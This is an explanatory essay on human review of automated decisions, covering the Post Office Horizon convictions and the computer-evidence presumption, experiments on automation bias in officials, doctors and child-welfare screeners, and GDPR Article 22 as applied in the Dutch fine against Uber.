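Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can usually see computer errors and that most errors come from what the operator typed. The duplicate transfer shows how these assumptions can mislead an investigator. Nothing on the screen looked wrong, and the log would show that the clerk had entered the transfer twice, so the investigator would probably blame her.

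A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the computer may have failed. But Fujitsu held that evidence, and the Post Office did not disclose what it knew. A defendant who asked for the records had to explain why they were relevant, which was hard to do without knowing what was in them. Misra at least had an expert. Many others pleaded guilty, and a lawyer with no way to challenge the figure would have struggled to advise them not to.

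The rule's own contribution to the convictions is less clear. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) notes that prosecutors apparently did not formally invoke it in the Horizon cases, and in Misra's trial they called Jenkins to defend the system. Section 69 might not have prevented her conviction, because a court that accepted his evidence could have found that the section's conditions were met. In 1993 the House of Lords even allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's till records under the section.

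In the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force, some Post Office branches used an accounting program called Capture, which preceded Horizon. People who say they were wrongly accused because of it are now taking their convictions to the Court of Appeal. Section 69 evidently did not prevent their prosecutions, though some defendants may have pleaded guilty before anybody had to prove that the software worked.

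### Clearing the convicted

Appeals were slow, so in 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions by statute. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act covers whole categories of offence, and no court examined the individual cases. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who had stolen. They judged this better than making hundreds of innocent people, some of them old or afraid of the courts, prove their cases one by one. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the Act has quashed 611 convictions and that 174 people had not answered letters asking about their convictions. By the end of January 2026 claimants had received about £1.44 billion.

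The inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report, on compensation and the harm to sub-postmasters and their families, in July 2025. Williams found that senior people at the Post Office knew the pre-2010 system could make errors, yet the Post Office and Fujitsu "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data were accurate. He saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of their treatment. His more substantial report had not yet been published when Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) appeared.

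As with Robodebt, the problem of many hands makes it hard to assign blame, but here the police are also investigating. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, the police hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, more than 17 years after Misra's trial, but have warned that it could take up to five years longer without more money.

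### Reform, and the case for some presumption

The Ministry of Justice sought views on the presumption between January and April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to bring back section 69, but withdrew it after the minister promised to listen, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. When she brought a revised version in March, the government was planning to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Peers complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could make her case "without having proper access to the system". The bill became law on 8 May 2026. In September the ministry still listed its consultation as closed with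 no published outcome, so the presumption appears to have survived into late 2026.

There is a good argument for keeping some version of the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that prosecutors use computer evidence in everything from complex fraud to high-volume cases such as driving offences. Phone records, bank statements and most photographs now come from computers too. If the prosecution had to prove every device reliable even when nobody doubted it, trials would take longer and guilty people would escape on technicalities. Under section 69, drivers challenged breath tests because the machine's clock was wrong, and in 1997 the House of Lords had to rule that a faulty clock did not matter if the machine had measured the alcohol correctly. The government also points out that reform would not stop a party from misleading the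 court, as reported in National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*.

This supports presuming reliability until someone raises a genuine dispute, but not making defendants find the fault themselves. When a defendant contests a figure that is central to the case, a court could require the prosecution to disclose the supplier's list of known faults. Fujitsu already kept such a list, so disclosing it would have taken little effort. The government has suggested treating messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates, which would spare many routine cases. Courts could also apply a stricter rule where computer evidence is decisive, but speed camera readings are often decisive too. Independent testing is a more useful distinction, because independent specialists test and approve speed cameras before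 the police may use them, whereas the Post Office relied on Fujitsu's word for Horizon.

Probable Futures, a group of academics, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. Police and courts increasingly use systems that produce probabilities, such as face-matching programs. "Operating properly" has no clear meaning for these systems, because a face-matching program can work as designed and still identify the wrong person.

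### What a person needs in order to disagree

The Horizon cases show that putting a person between the computer and the decision is not enough. Some people saw that the figure might be wrong, but to act on a doubt, a person needs access to the underlying evidence, the competence to interpret it, independence from anyone who gains if the figure stands, and a willingness to believe that the system may have failed. Jenkins had the access and the competence, but he worked for the supplier. McLachlan was competent, independent and willing to doubt, but he could not see the central records. Judge Critchlow could have helped him get them but thought it a waste of money. Experiments have tested how often officials defer to a machine's advice in this way.

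Some of the checking could be automated. Money transferred into one till should equal money transferred out of another, and a program can compare the two every night. But a person still had to treat a mismatch as a possible fault in Horizon instead of evidence against the sub-postmaster.

Independent reviewers could also have failed if they had looked at only one branch at a time. A single sub-postmaster who blames the computer is not very convincing, since a thief would say the same. Hundreds of sub-postmasters making that claim in unconnected branches are much harder to dismiss, but the helpline told many of them that nobody else was having problems. Computer Weekly published seven sub-postmasters' stories together in May 2009, 17 months before Misra's trial.

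## Experiments on officials who receive a machine's advice

Officials who check a machine's output can fail in two opposite ways. They can show automation bias, as many people did with Horizon's figures, or *algorithm aversion*, which means ignoring a program's advice after seeing that it is sometimes wrong. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An official makes an error of *omission* if she takes no action because a risk score failed to flag a child who is in danger. She makes an error of *commission* if she investigates a harmless family because the score flagged it, despite good evidence that nothing is wrong. Human review improves on the machine only if reviewers reject the output more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

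### A prediction about a teacher

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, the political scientists Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, by asking people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that human experts had. Automation bias should lead people to follow the prediction more often when they think it came from an algorithm, but the first study, with 605 participants, did not find this effect.

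This comparison could miss part of the problem. Suppose that 40% of participants follow the algorithm and 40% follow the experts when the same evidence contradicts them. The participants show no special trust in machines, but 40% have still acted on advice they had reason to doubt. A teacher who loses her job because of that advice has the same complaint whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The result counts against the idea that people give advice extra weight just because a computer produced it, but it does not show that they are good at rejecting bad advice.

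The second study, with 904 participants, repeated the test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Following advice when it fits a stereotype is called *selective adherence*. The study again found no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice.

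Selective adherence can make human review a source of discrimination even if the program's errors fall equally on majority and minority groups. Suppose a program wrongly predicts poor performance for 50 majority teachers and 50 minority teachers. If reviewers correct 30 of the errors about majority teachers but only 20 of those about minority teachers, their review leaves 20 majority teachers and 30 minority teachers with wrong predictions.

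In the third study, 1,345 civil servants did the task and showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may wear off. Alternatively, the civil servants may have guessed what the study was testing, or they may be more careful than the public in such decisions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

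A survey about an invented teacher also leaves out the backlog, supervisor and colleagues that influence a real decision. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research that addresses such biases together with the organisational problems that can follow from them.

### Advice in words

A language model can give an official an argument for its answer. Checking the argument may reveal a mistake, but a plausible argument may also make a wrong answer harder to reject.

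A small trial suggests that a machine's wrong advice can mislead doctors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and all could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average.

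The trial had no group that worked without a language model, so it measures the harm done by the model's errors, not the overall effect of using one. A real model might make such errors in far fewer than half of its answers. Doctors can also usually check a diagnosis against shared medical knowledge, but an official who predicts whether a child will come to harm has no such standard.

The hospital or agency at least needs to know that its staff are receiving advice. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, particularly support for children with special educational needs. Some interviewees said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and entering internal case notes into it. One described an increase of well over a thousand users a month in council traffic to it, though this is a single person's account. A council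 with no record of what the model recommended cannot find out how often its staff followed bad recommendations.

### A hotline with the wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that officials can correct a machine comes from an accident with Allegheny County's 1-to-20 risk score for families. Since August 2016, screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline have seen this score when deciding whether a report needs an investigation. If a child's risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the program labels the investigation mandatory, but a screener can close the report with a supervisor's approval.

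After the launch, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so the program missed facts about some families and displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off.

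| What the screener saw | Share of reports investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| "Mandatory" label, all reports | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that should not have appeared | 57% |

If the screeners had followed the displayed scores, the first two rows would match, and so would the last two. Later events suggest that the screeners were often right about the scores that were too low. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, but for only 15% of the rest.

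The screeners corrected scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high. Reports that deserved the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the program displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. But families who wrongly received the label were still investigated 57% of the time, and the researchers found no clear sign that screeners corrected inflated scores below the mandatory level. Screeners presumably feared missing an endangered child more than sending a social worker to a harmless family. That priority is defensible, but it meant the review protected children better than it protected families from needless investigations.

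The screeners did take the program into account, since the investigation rate for reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They could correct for the fault without noticing it because they formed their own view from the call and the files, and often gave that view more weight than the score on the screen. Their overrides corrected many individual cases, but the fault went undetected for some time. To find a fault of this kind, an agency has to recalculate scores and compare them with the ones displayed.

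De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed with county staff what had made these corrections possible. The screeners could still open the administrative records, which contained the right information even when the program had read it as zero. They had time to check the records and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. The program showed them only a number, not the facts behind it. Seeing those facts might have helped them spot the error, but might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records. The researchers could not test any of these factors separately. Experience is the most worrying factor because a screener hired today has never worked without the program.

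### When the score comes last

The Allegheny records show what screeners did but not why. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers spent about 12 minutes discussing each report. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score from 1 to 20, but only after their initial discussion. In transcripts covering 207 reports, including those reviewed without a score, the researchers found only two cases in which the score changed a decision. In both, a high score led the team to act on a report it had meant to close.

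The caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their decision. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative, and when a score contradicted their decision they usually looked for a flaw in the program. Some of the flaws they named were real. The program used historical records but not the current report, so it could not account for a mother having just injured her child or a family already seeing a social worker. But the caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the program didn't use those records. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know what the scores meant.

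They were in effect following advice when it fitted their view of the case, which resembles selective adherence, except that there the advice has to fit a stereotype. It is unclear whether this made their decisions worse, because the transcripts do not show what happened to the children. Even the highest score meant a 35% chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, so a team that closed such a report was not necessarily wrong. Still, Meehl's warning that people find too many exceptions to a formula applies to a team that can explain away almost any score. The findings come from a single county soon after it introduced the program, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them.

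### Oversight that protects the system

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that legislators should rely on reviewers at all. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. Second, if reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring review makes a faulty system look safe without making it safer. A government that wants to use a doubtful program can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and the company that sold the program can then more easily avoid responsibility for the harm.

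Green's argument concerns an agency's choices before a program handles its first case. If the agency could not have offered human review as reassurance, it might have had to fix the program or give it up. Green therefore compares the reviewed program with a better program or none at all. Defenders of human review often compare it with the same program without a reviewer, and on that comparison a reviewer who catches even a few errors looks worthwhile.

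The Allegheny study weakens Green's factual claim, because the screeners corrected many errors, but it fits his proposal quite well. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Allegheny County could have offered its override data as evidence, but only after using the program for more than a year. An agency with a new system would have to rely on trials with old or invented cases, which are weaker evidence of how staff will behave with real families and a full caseload.

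*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about what happens to the reviewer when a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, but that this protects the system at the operator's expense. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, notes in its summary of her work that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

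A standard example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. The valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut and made decisions that worsened the accident. They took much of the blame. *This morning's Observer column* compares their position with that of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

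The safety driver is a harder case, because police found that she had been streaming a television programme. She had some control and did not use it, so some of the blame was fair. But people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours when it almost never needs intervention, and Uber could have foreseen this when it designed her job. The idea of a crumple zone is useful when it prompts people to ask how much an operator could have done, but it would be misused if it excused every operator who could blame a machine.

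A reviewer in an office can end up in the same position if her employer gives her too little time. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that people who oversee automated bans on email accounts "are on a tight schedule". At Douglas County's pace of 12 minutes a case, a reviewer could handle 40 cases in an eight-hour day. If her employer assigned her 300, she would have about a minute and a half for each decision that carried her name.

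Blame can also shift from the official to the program, as in Albright's account of the Kentucky bail judges. A judge has the standing to put some of the blame on a program, but a junior reviewer who says she followed its advice may only be admitting that she failed to check it.

### What helps

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice, and one in which having to account for their decisions to others made people less prone to automation bias. An agency can give staff more time and hold them accountable, but these measures conflict if staff must answer mainly for how many cases they close. Authority to override also matters. The Allegheny screeners could close a mandatory case with a supervisor's approval, whereas Australia's home-care assessors cannot override their algorithm at all.

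The evidence for training is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained and still scored lower when the model's advice was wrong, though untrained doctors might have done worse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some officials more deferential. Practice on cases where the program is known to be wrong seems more promising, but the study did not test it.

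Explanations help less than one might expect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct, as well as evidence that explanations can mislead people. An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it points to something she can check, such as an arrest record that belongs to someone else. She cannot find that error from a list of the factors that generally count most.

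Some designs instead make people think before they see the advice or accept it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 participants. The designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a milder version, in which an extra button on some topics slowed access to a language model's answer and reminded users of their own expertise. Users consulted the model less on those topics, with little effect on their accuracy. However, their behaviour also changed on topics without the button, so an agency could not assume that the delay would affect only the cases it was meant for.

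In Douglas County, teams discussed each report before looking at the score. This precaution against deferring to the score can go too far, because it also gives the team a decision to defend. If the score is more accurate than the team on some kinds of case, most of that advantage is lost.

An agency can monitor the balance by measuring overrides, but it needs more than the overall rate. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and each office overrides 200.

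| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 90 of 100 | 110 of 900 | 120 |
| Office B | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 260 |

Both offices override 20% of outputs, but Office B's reviewers reject right and wrong outputs equally often, so they are no better than chance at spotting errors. Even Office A's errors rise from 100 to 120, because its reviewers correct 90 wrong outputs but overturn 110 right ones. Its review may still be worthwhile if the errors it removes do much more harm than the ones it adds. To measure this, the agency needs to know which outputs were wrong. It can have independent staff re-examine a random sample, or mix old cases with known answers into the reviewers' work. Breaking down the results by ethnic group would also reveal selective adherence.

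### What affected people say

A human reviewer may be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, if the people she makes decisions about want her there. Early studies suggested that their views depend heavily on the decision. *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, by Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018), reports three experiments on decisions such as loans and insurance quotes. Participants complained that algorithms were arbitrary, generalised from other people and robbed them of dignity. No style of explanation proved best. For *In AI we trust?*, Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands and found them worried about automated decisions in general. But when they judged specific decisions in the media, health and the courts, they often rated AI as highly as human experts or higher.

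In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about four kinds of decision. Each participant read about one and rated how acceptable it would be for a human or an automated system to make the assessment. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

| Decision | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
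| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Length of a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

The preference for humans was strong in hiring and mortgages, fairly weak in sentencing and not significant in insurance. Participants valued people's ability to consider circumstances missing from the data, such as why a recent immigrant has a short credit history, but worried about people's prejudice and bad moods. The low rating for human sentencing is surprising, but many Americans may have objected to a company making the decision, as it did in these scenarios, rather than to judges.

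Most participants also said they would accept a biased system in exchange for accuracy. In the sentencing scenario, 80% chose the more accurate options, including 45% who accepted strong favouritism. This does not show that they were indifferent to discrimination, because the study's example of bias was favouritism towards brunettes and the unbiased option gave highly incorrect results. People might answer differently if the system favoured white defendants.

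The participants were paid members of an online panel, and the researchers did not know whether any of them had faced such a decision, which can greatly affect people's views. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) surveyed 2,449 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide welfare claims faster but make more mistakes. Benefit claimants were much less willing than other people to accept this trade-off. The others overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately. Only about a fifth of a representative American sample were claimants, so a public average would mostly reflect the views of people who would never wait for the money or lose it by mistake. The same problem could arise with Green's democratic review if voters who do not claim benefits approve a system for those who do.

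Stated preferences are good evidence of what people will accept and what they find disrespectful. Designers can also learn from them about circumstances that a form has no field for. But stated preferences cannot show that a decision is accurate or treats like cases alike. One of Bosri and colleagues' participants wrote that an automated system "is not racist", while others expected it to repeat past discrimination, and only an audit of its decisions could show who was right. If loan officers refuse immigrants twice as often as other applicants with the same finances, their decisions are unfair even if every applicant asked for a human to decide.

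Some people may also want a human to decide because they hope for leniency. A bank can let customers choose between a human and the program, provided it checks that the choice does not disadvantage those who prefer the program. But a child-welfare hotline cannot let the parents choose, because the decision also affects the child.

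## The Uber fine and the legal right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain important decisions that a computer makes alone. This is firmer protection than a bank's offer to let customers choose between a loan officer and a program, which the bank can withdraw. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824.99 million, the second-largest GDPR fine to date, for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions.

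### How drivers lost their accounts

The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French regulator in 2020. The AP took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the AP's findings for 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customers' reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent.

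Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* lists among the signs of fraud unnecessary detours that inflated the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. If a passenger asks a driver to pick up a friend on the way to the airport, the record shows a long route and a high fare, much as it would if the driver had cheated a tourist. As with the bank deposits in South Africa, the record is accurate but leaves out the reason for the detour.

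CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, says the AP classed the deactivations as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports only that Uber says it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That would imply that it once did, though the wording may just be a loose paraphrase. When The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared, neither side had published the full decision, so outsiders could not examine the AP's evidence.

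An earlier Dutch case suggests how the two sides might describe the same facts so differently: a company can employ reviewers and still, in law, have no human intervention. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a team in Kraków had investigated every suspicion of fraud by hand. In April 2023 the court ruled that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". A legal note on Mondaq attributes a similar view to the AP, that Uber may rely on human review only if the reviewer can actually change the outcome.

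Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But such a small number also makes it harder to argue that human review was impractical. One employee spending an hour on each driver would have finished in about three weeks. South Africa's government could at least argue that its officials couldn't handle 15 million checks a month. Human review is harder to defend for the fraud suspensions, because the AP has not said how many there were, and a driver who really is cheating may overcharge more passengers before a reviewer gets to his case.

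The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the legal maximum, 4% of worldwide turnover, would have been about €1.78 billion. The AP imposed a little under half that. Uber may never pay the full amount, since a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge.

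### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 applies to a decision that is based *solely* on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. It does not prevent a company from scoring its drivers or dismissing them. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) explains "solely" as without meaningful human involvement, and its examples of significant effects include online credit applications and automated recruitment. A driver who loses his account loses his income from Uber at once, so the AP readily found that the effects requirement was met.

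Even then, an organisation may let the computer decide in three situations:

- The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

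The name "a right to a human decision" is therefore slightly misleading. Where an exception applies, the computer may decide first, and a person looks at the case only if someone asks. Many people will not ask. According to PPC Land, an AP survey found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask.

The contract exception could become much wider. Currently, an organisation can hardly argue that automation is necessary if an employee could make the decision instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an organisation should no longer be barred from deciding by computer alone just because a person could make the decision. According to PPC Land, the case against Uber would have looked different under that text. Uber would still have had trouble if the safeguards had stayed as they are, because drivers cannot contest an automated decision they do not know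 about.

### When a score is already the decision

Because the rule covers decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Courts and regulators had begun to reject this tactic before the Uber fine. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, reported in a review of European cases that processing can sometimes count as solely automated even when a person is involved.

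The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau (Noguera, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it her score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. It also argued that it had made no decision about her, since it had supplied a number and the bank had refused the loan.

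The same distinction between output and decision applied to the woman who scored 540. The court accepted that the bank makes a decision, but held that SCHUFA's scoring is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank had decided, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

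The court gave no figure for "strongly", and a refusal rate alone doesn't show how strongly a bank's loan officers rely on a score. If they refuse 990 of 1,000 people who score below the bank's threshold, the score seems to determine the outcome. If they refuse only 600, it looks like one consideration among several. But officers who examined every file carefully would also refuse 990 people if 990 were bad risks.

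A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with how automated decisions must be explained. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data had been used and how, in terms she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit bureau claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the bureau's interest in secrecy. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin, where the judges upheld his sentence without learning how COMPAS worked.

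### Choosing whose benefits to review

The line between advising and deciding is less clear in a trial by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The department is testing a machine learning model that picks out which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to examine more closely. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's assurance that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected claim.

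A British court would not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after the UK left the EU, but could take it into account. The test probably favours the department when applied to the decision about money. Unlike a low credit score, which is a reason to refuse a loan, a flag from this model is only a reason to examine the claim. If the official checks the claimant's payslips and bank statements, and would reach the same conclusion about somebody the model had not picked, she is not drawing strongly on the flag. But she might read an unexplained deposit as undeclared income because she knows that a program selected the claim. The department could reduce this risk by mixing in claims chosen at random and not telling staff which are which.

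Selecting a claimant for review is itself a decision, and the promise about staff does not cover it. If the department opens a review without anyone considering the model's choice, the selection is wholly automated, and the legal argument would then be about its effect. Having to upload some documents is probably not as serious as being refused credit. But if a claimant missed the deadline because she was in hospital and her payments stopped, the model's choice would have led to the loss of her income before any official had looked at her evidence.

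Better selection could also help claimants. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. At that rate, the department finds 2,100 errors in 10,000 reviews and reviews 7,900 people unnecessarily. If the model doubled the rate to 42%, the department could find as many errors in 5,000 reviews and would review only 2,900 people unnecessarily. But the burden may fall unevenly. The group says earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

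The department says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. This is reasonable if people could use the criteria to avoid detection, but it recreates the gap that worried the EU judges. The official can explain her decision about the money, but she probably cannot explain why the model chose that claim. An independent body could examine the criteria in private, as the EU court requires for trade secrets, and check whether the model still selects disabled claimants more often.

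### What other laws ask of the reviewer

Several newer laws describe the human reviewer in more detail than Article 22 does. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) sets out the American rules and the revised European dates, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) describes the change in British law.

| Law | Who must comply | What it asks of the human | Applies from |
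|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI, such as systems that assess benefit claims, creditworthiness or workers | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse the output | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public bodies and companies that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person asks, and consider her challenge | February 2026 |
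| California's automated-decision regulations | Businesses that replace, or substantially replace, human decisions on jobs, housing, education, finance or healthcare | Understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Give meaningful review and reconsideration, as far as commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027, with enforcement restricted |

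The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Article 14 mainly requires the maker to design the system so that a person can oversee it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article lets an individual demand that someone review their case.

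The Act also covers only artificial intelligence, not programs that simply apply rules people wrote. A program that removes every driver whose average rating falls below a fixed number would probably be outside it, as Robodebt's averaging would have been. Article 22 covers both kinds of program, because it depends on how the decision affects someone, however sophisticated the software is.

The British law is more permissive than Article 22. For most kinds of data, an organisation no longer has to fit within the three exceptions and can rely on its own legitimate interests. In return, it must tell people about its automated decisions and let them contest the result and get a human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health records. Mills & Reeve do not think the looser rules would have made Uber's process lawful in Britain. Under the Act, anyone assessing whether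 a person was meaningfully involved in a decision must also consider how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. That is fairly close to asking whether the person involved drew strongly on a score.

California and Colorado differ over systems that only advise. California's rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business whose reviewer meets the three requirements, because the business has not replaced human decision-making. Colorado's law can still apply when a person makes the final decision, if the technology materially influenced it. After an adverse decision, the business has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person affected may then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the case.

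Colorado's broader protection is uncertain in practice. In May 2026, after the federal government had joined a lawsuit against the state's original AI law, lawmakers replaced that law with SB 26-189. A court order from April bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations of either version that occur before a certain date, which depends on when the court rules on whether to block the law temporarily. The company that sued does not have to ask for that block until Colorado has adopted its final regulations. The phrase "commercially reasonable" also weakens the protection, because a business may argue that reviewing many small decisions would cost too much.

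A separate EU directive on platform work covers drivers like those in the Uber case. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

### Why a person at all

Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said of the deactivations, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes more of her statement, none of which depends on how often the software was wrong. Article 22 doesn't depend on that either, so Uber's procedure would have breached it even if every suspended driver had been cheating. The right therefore needs a justification that holds even when the software is accurate.

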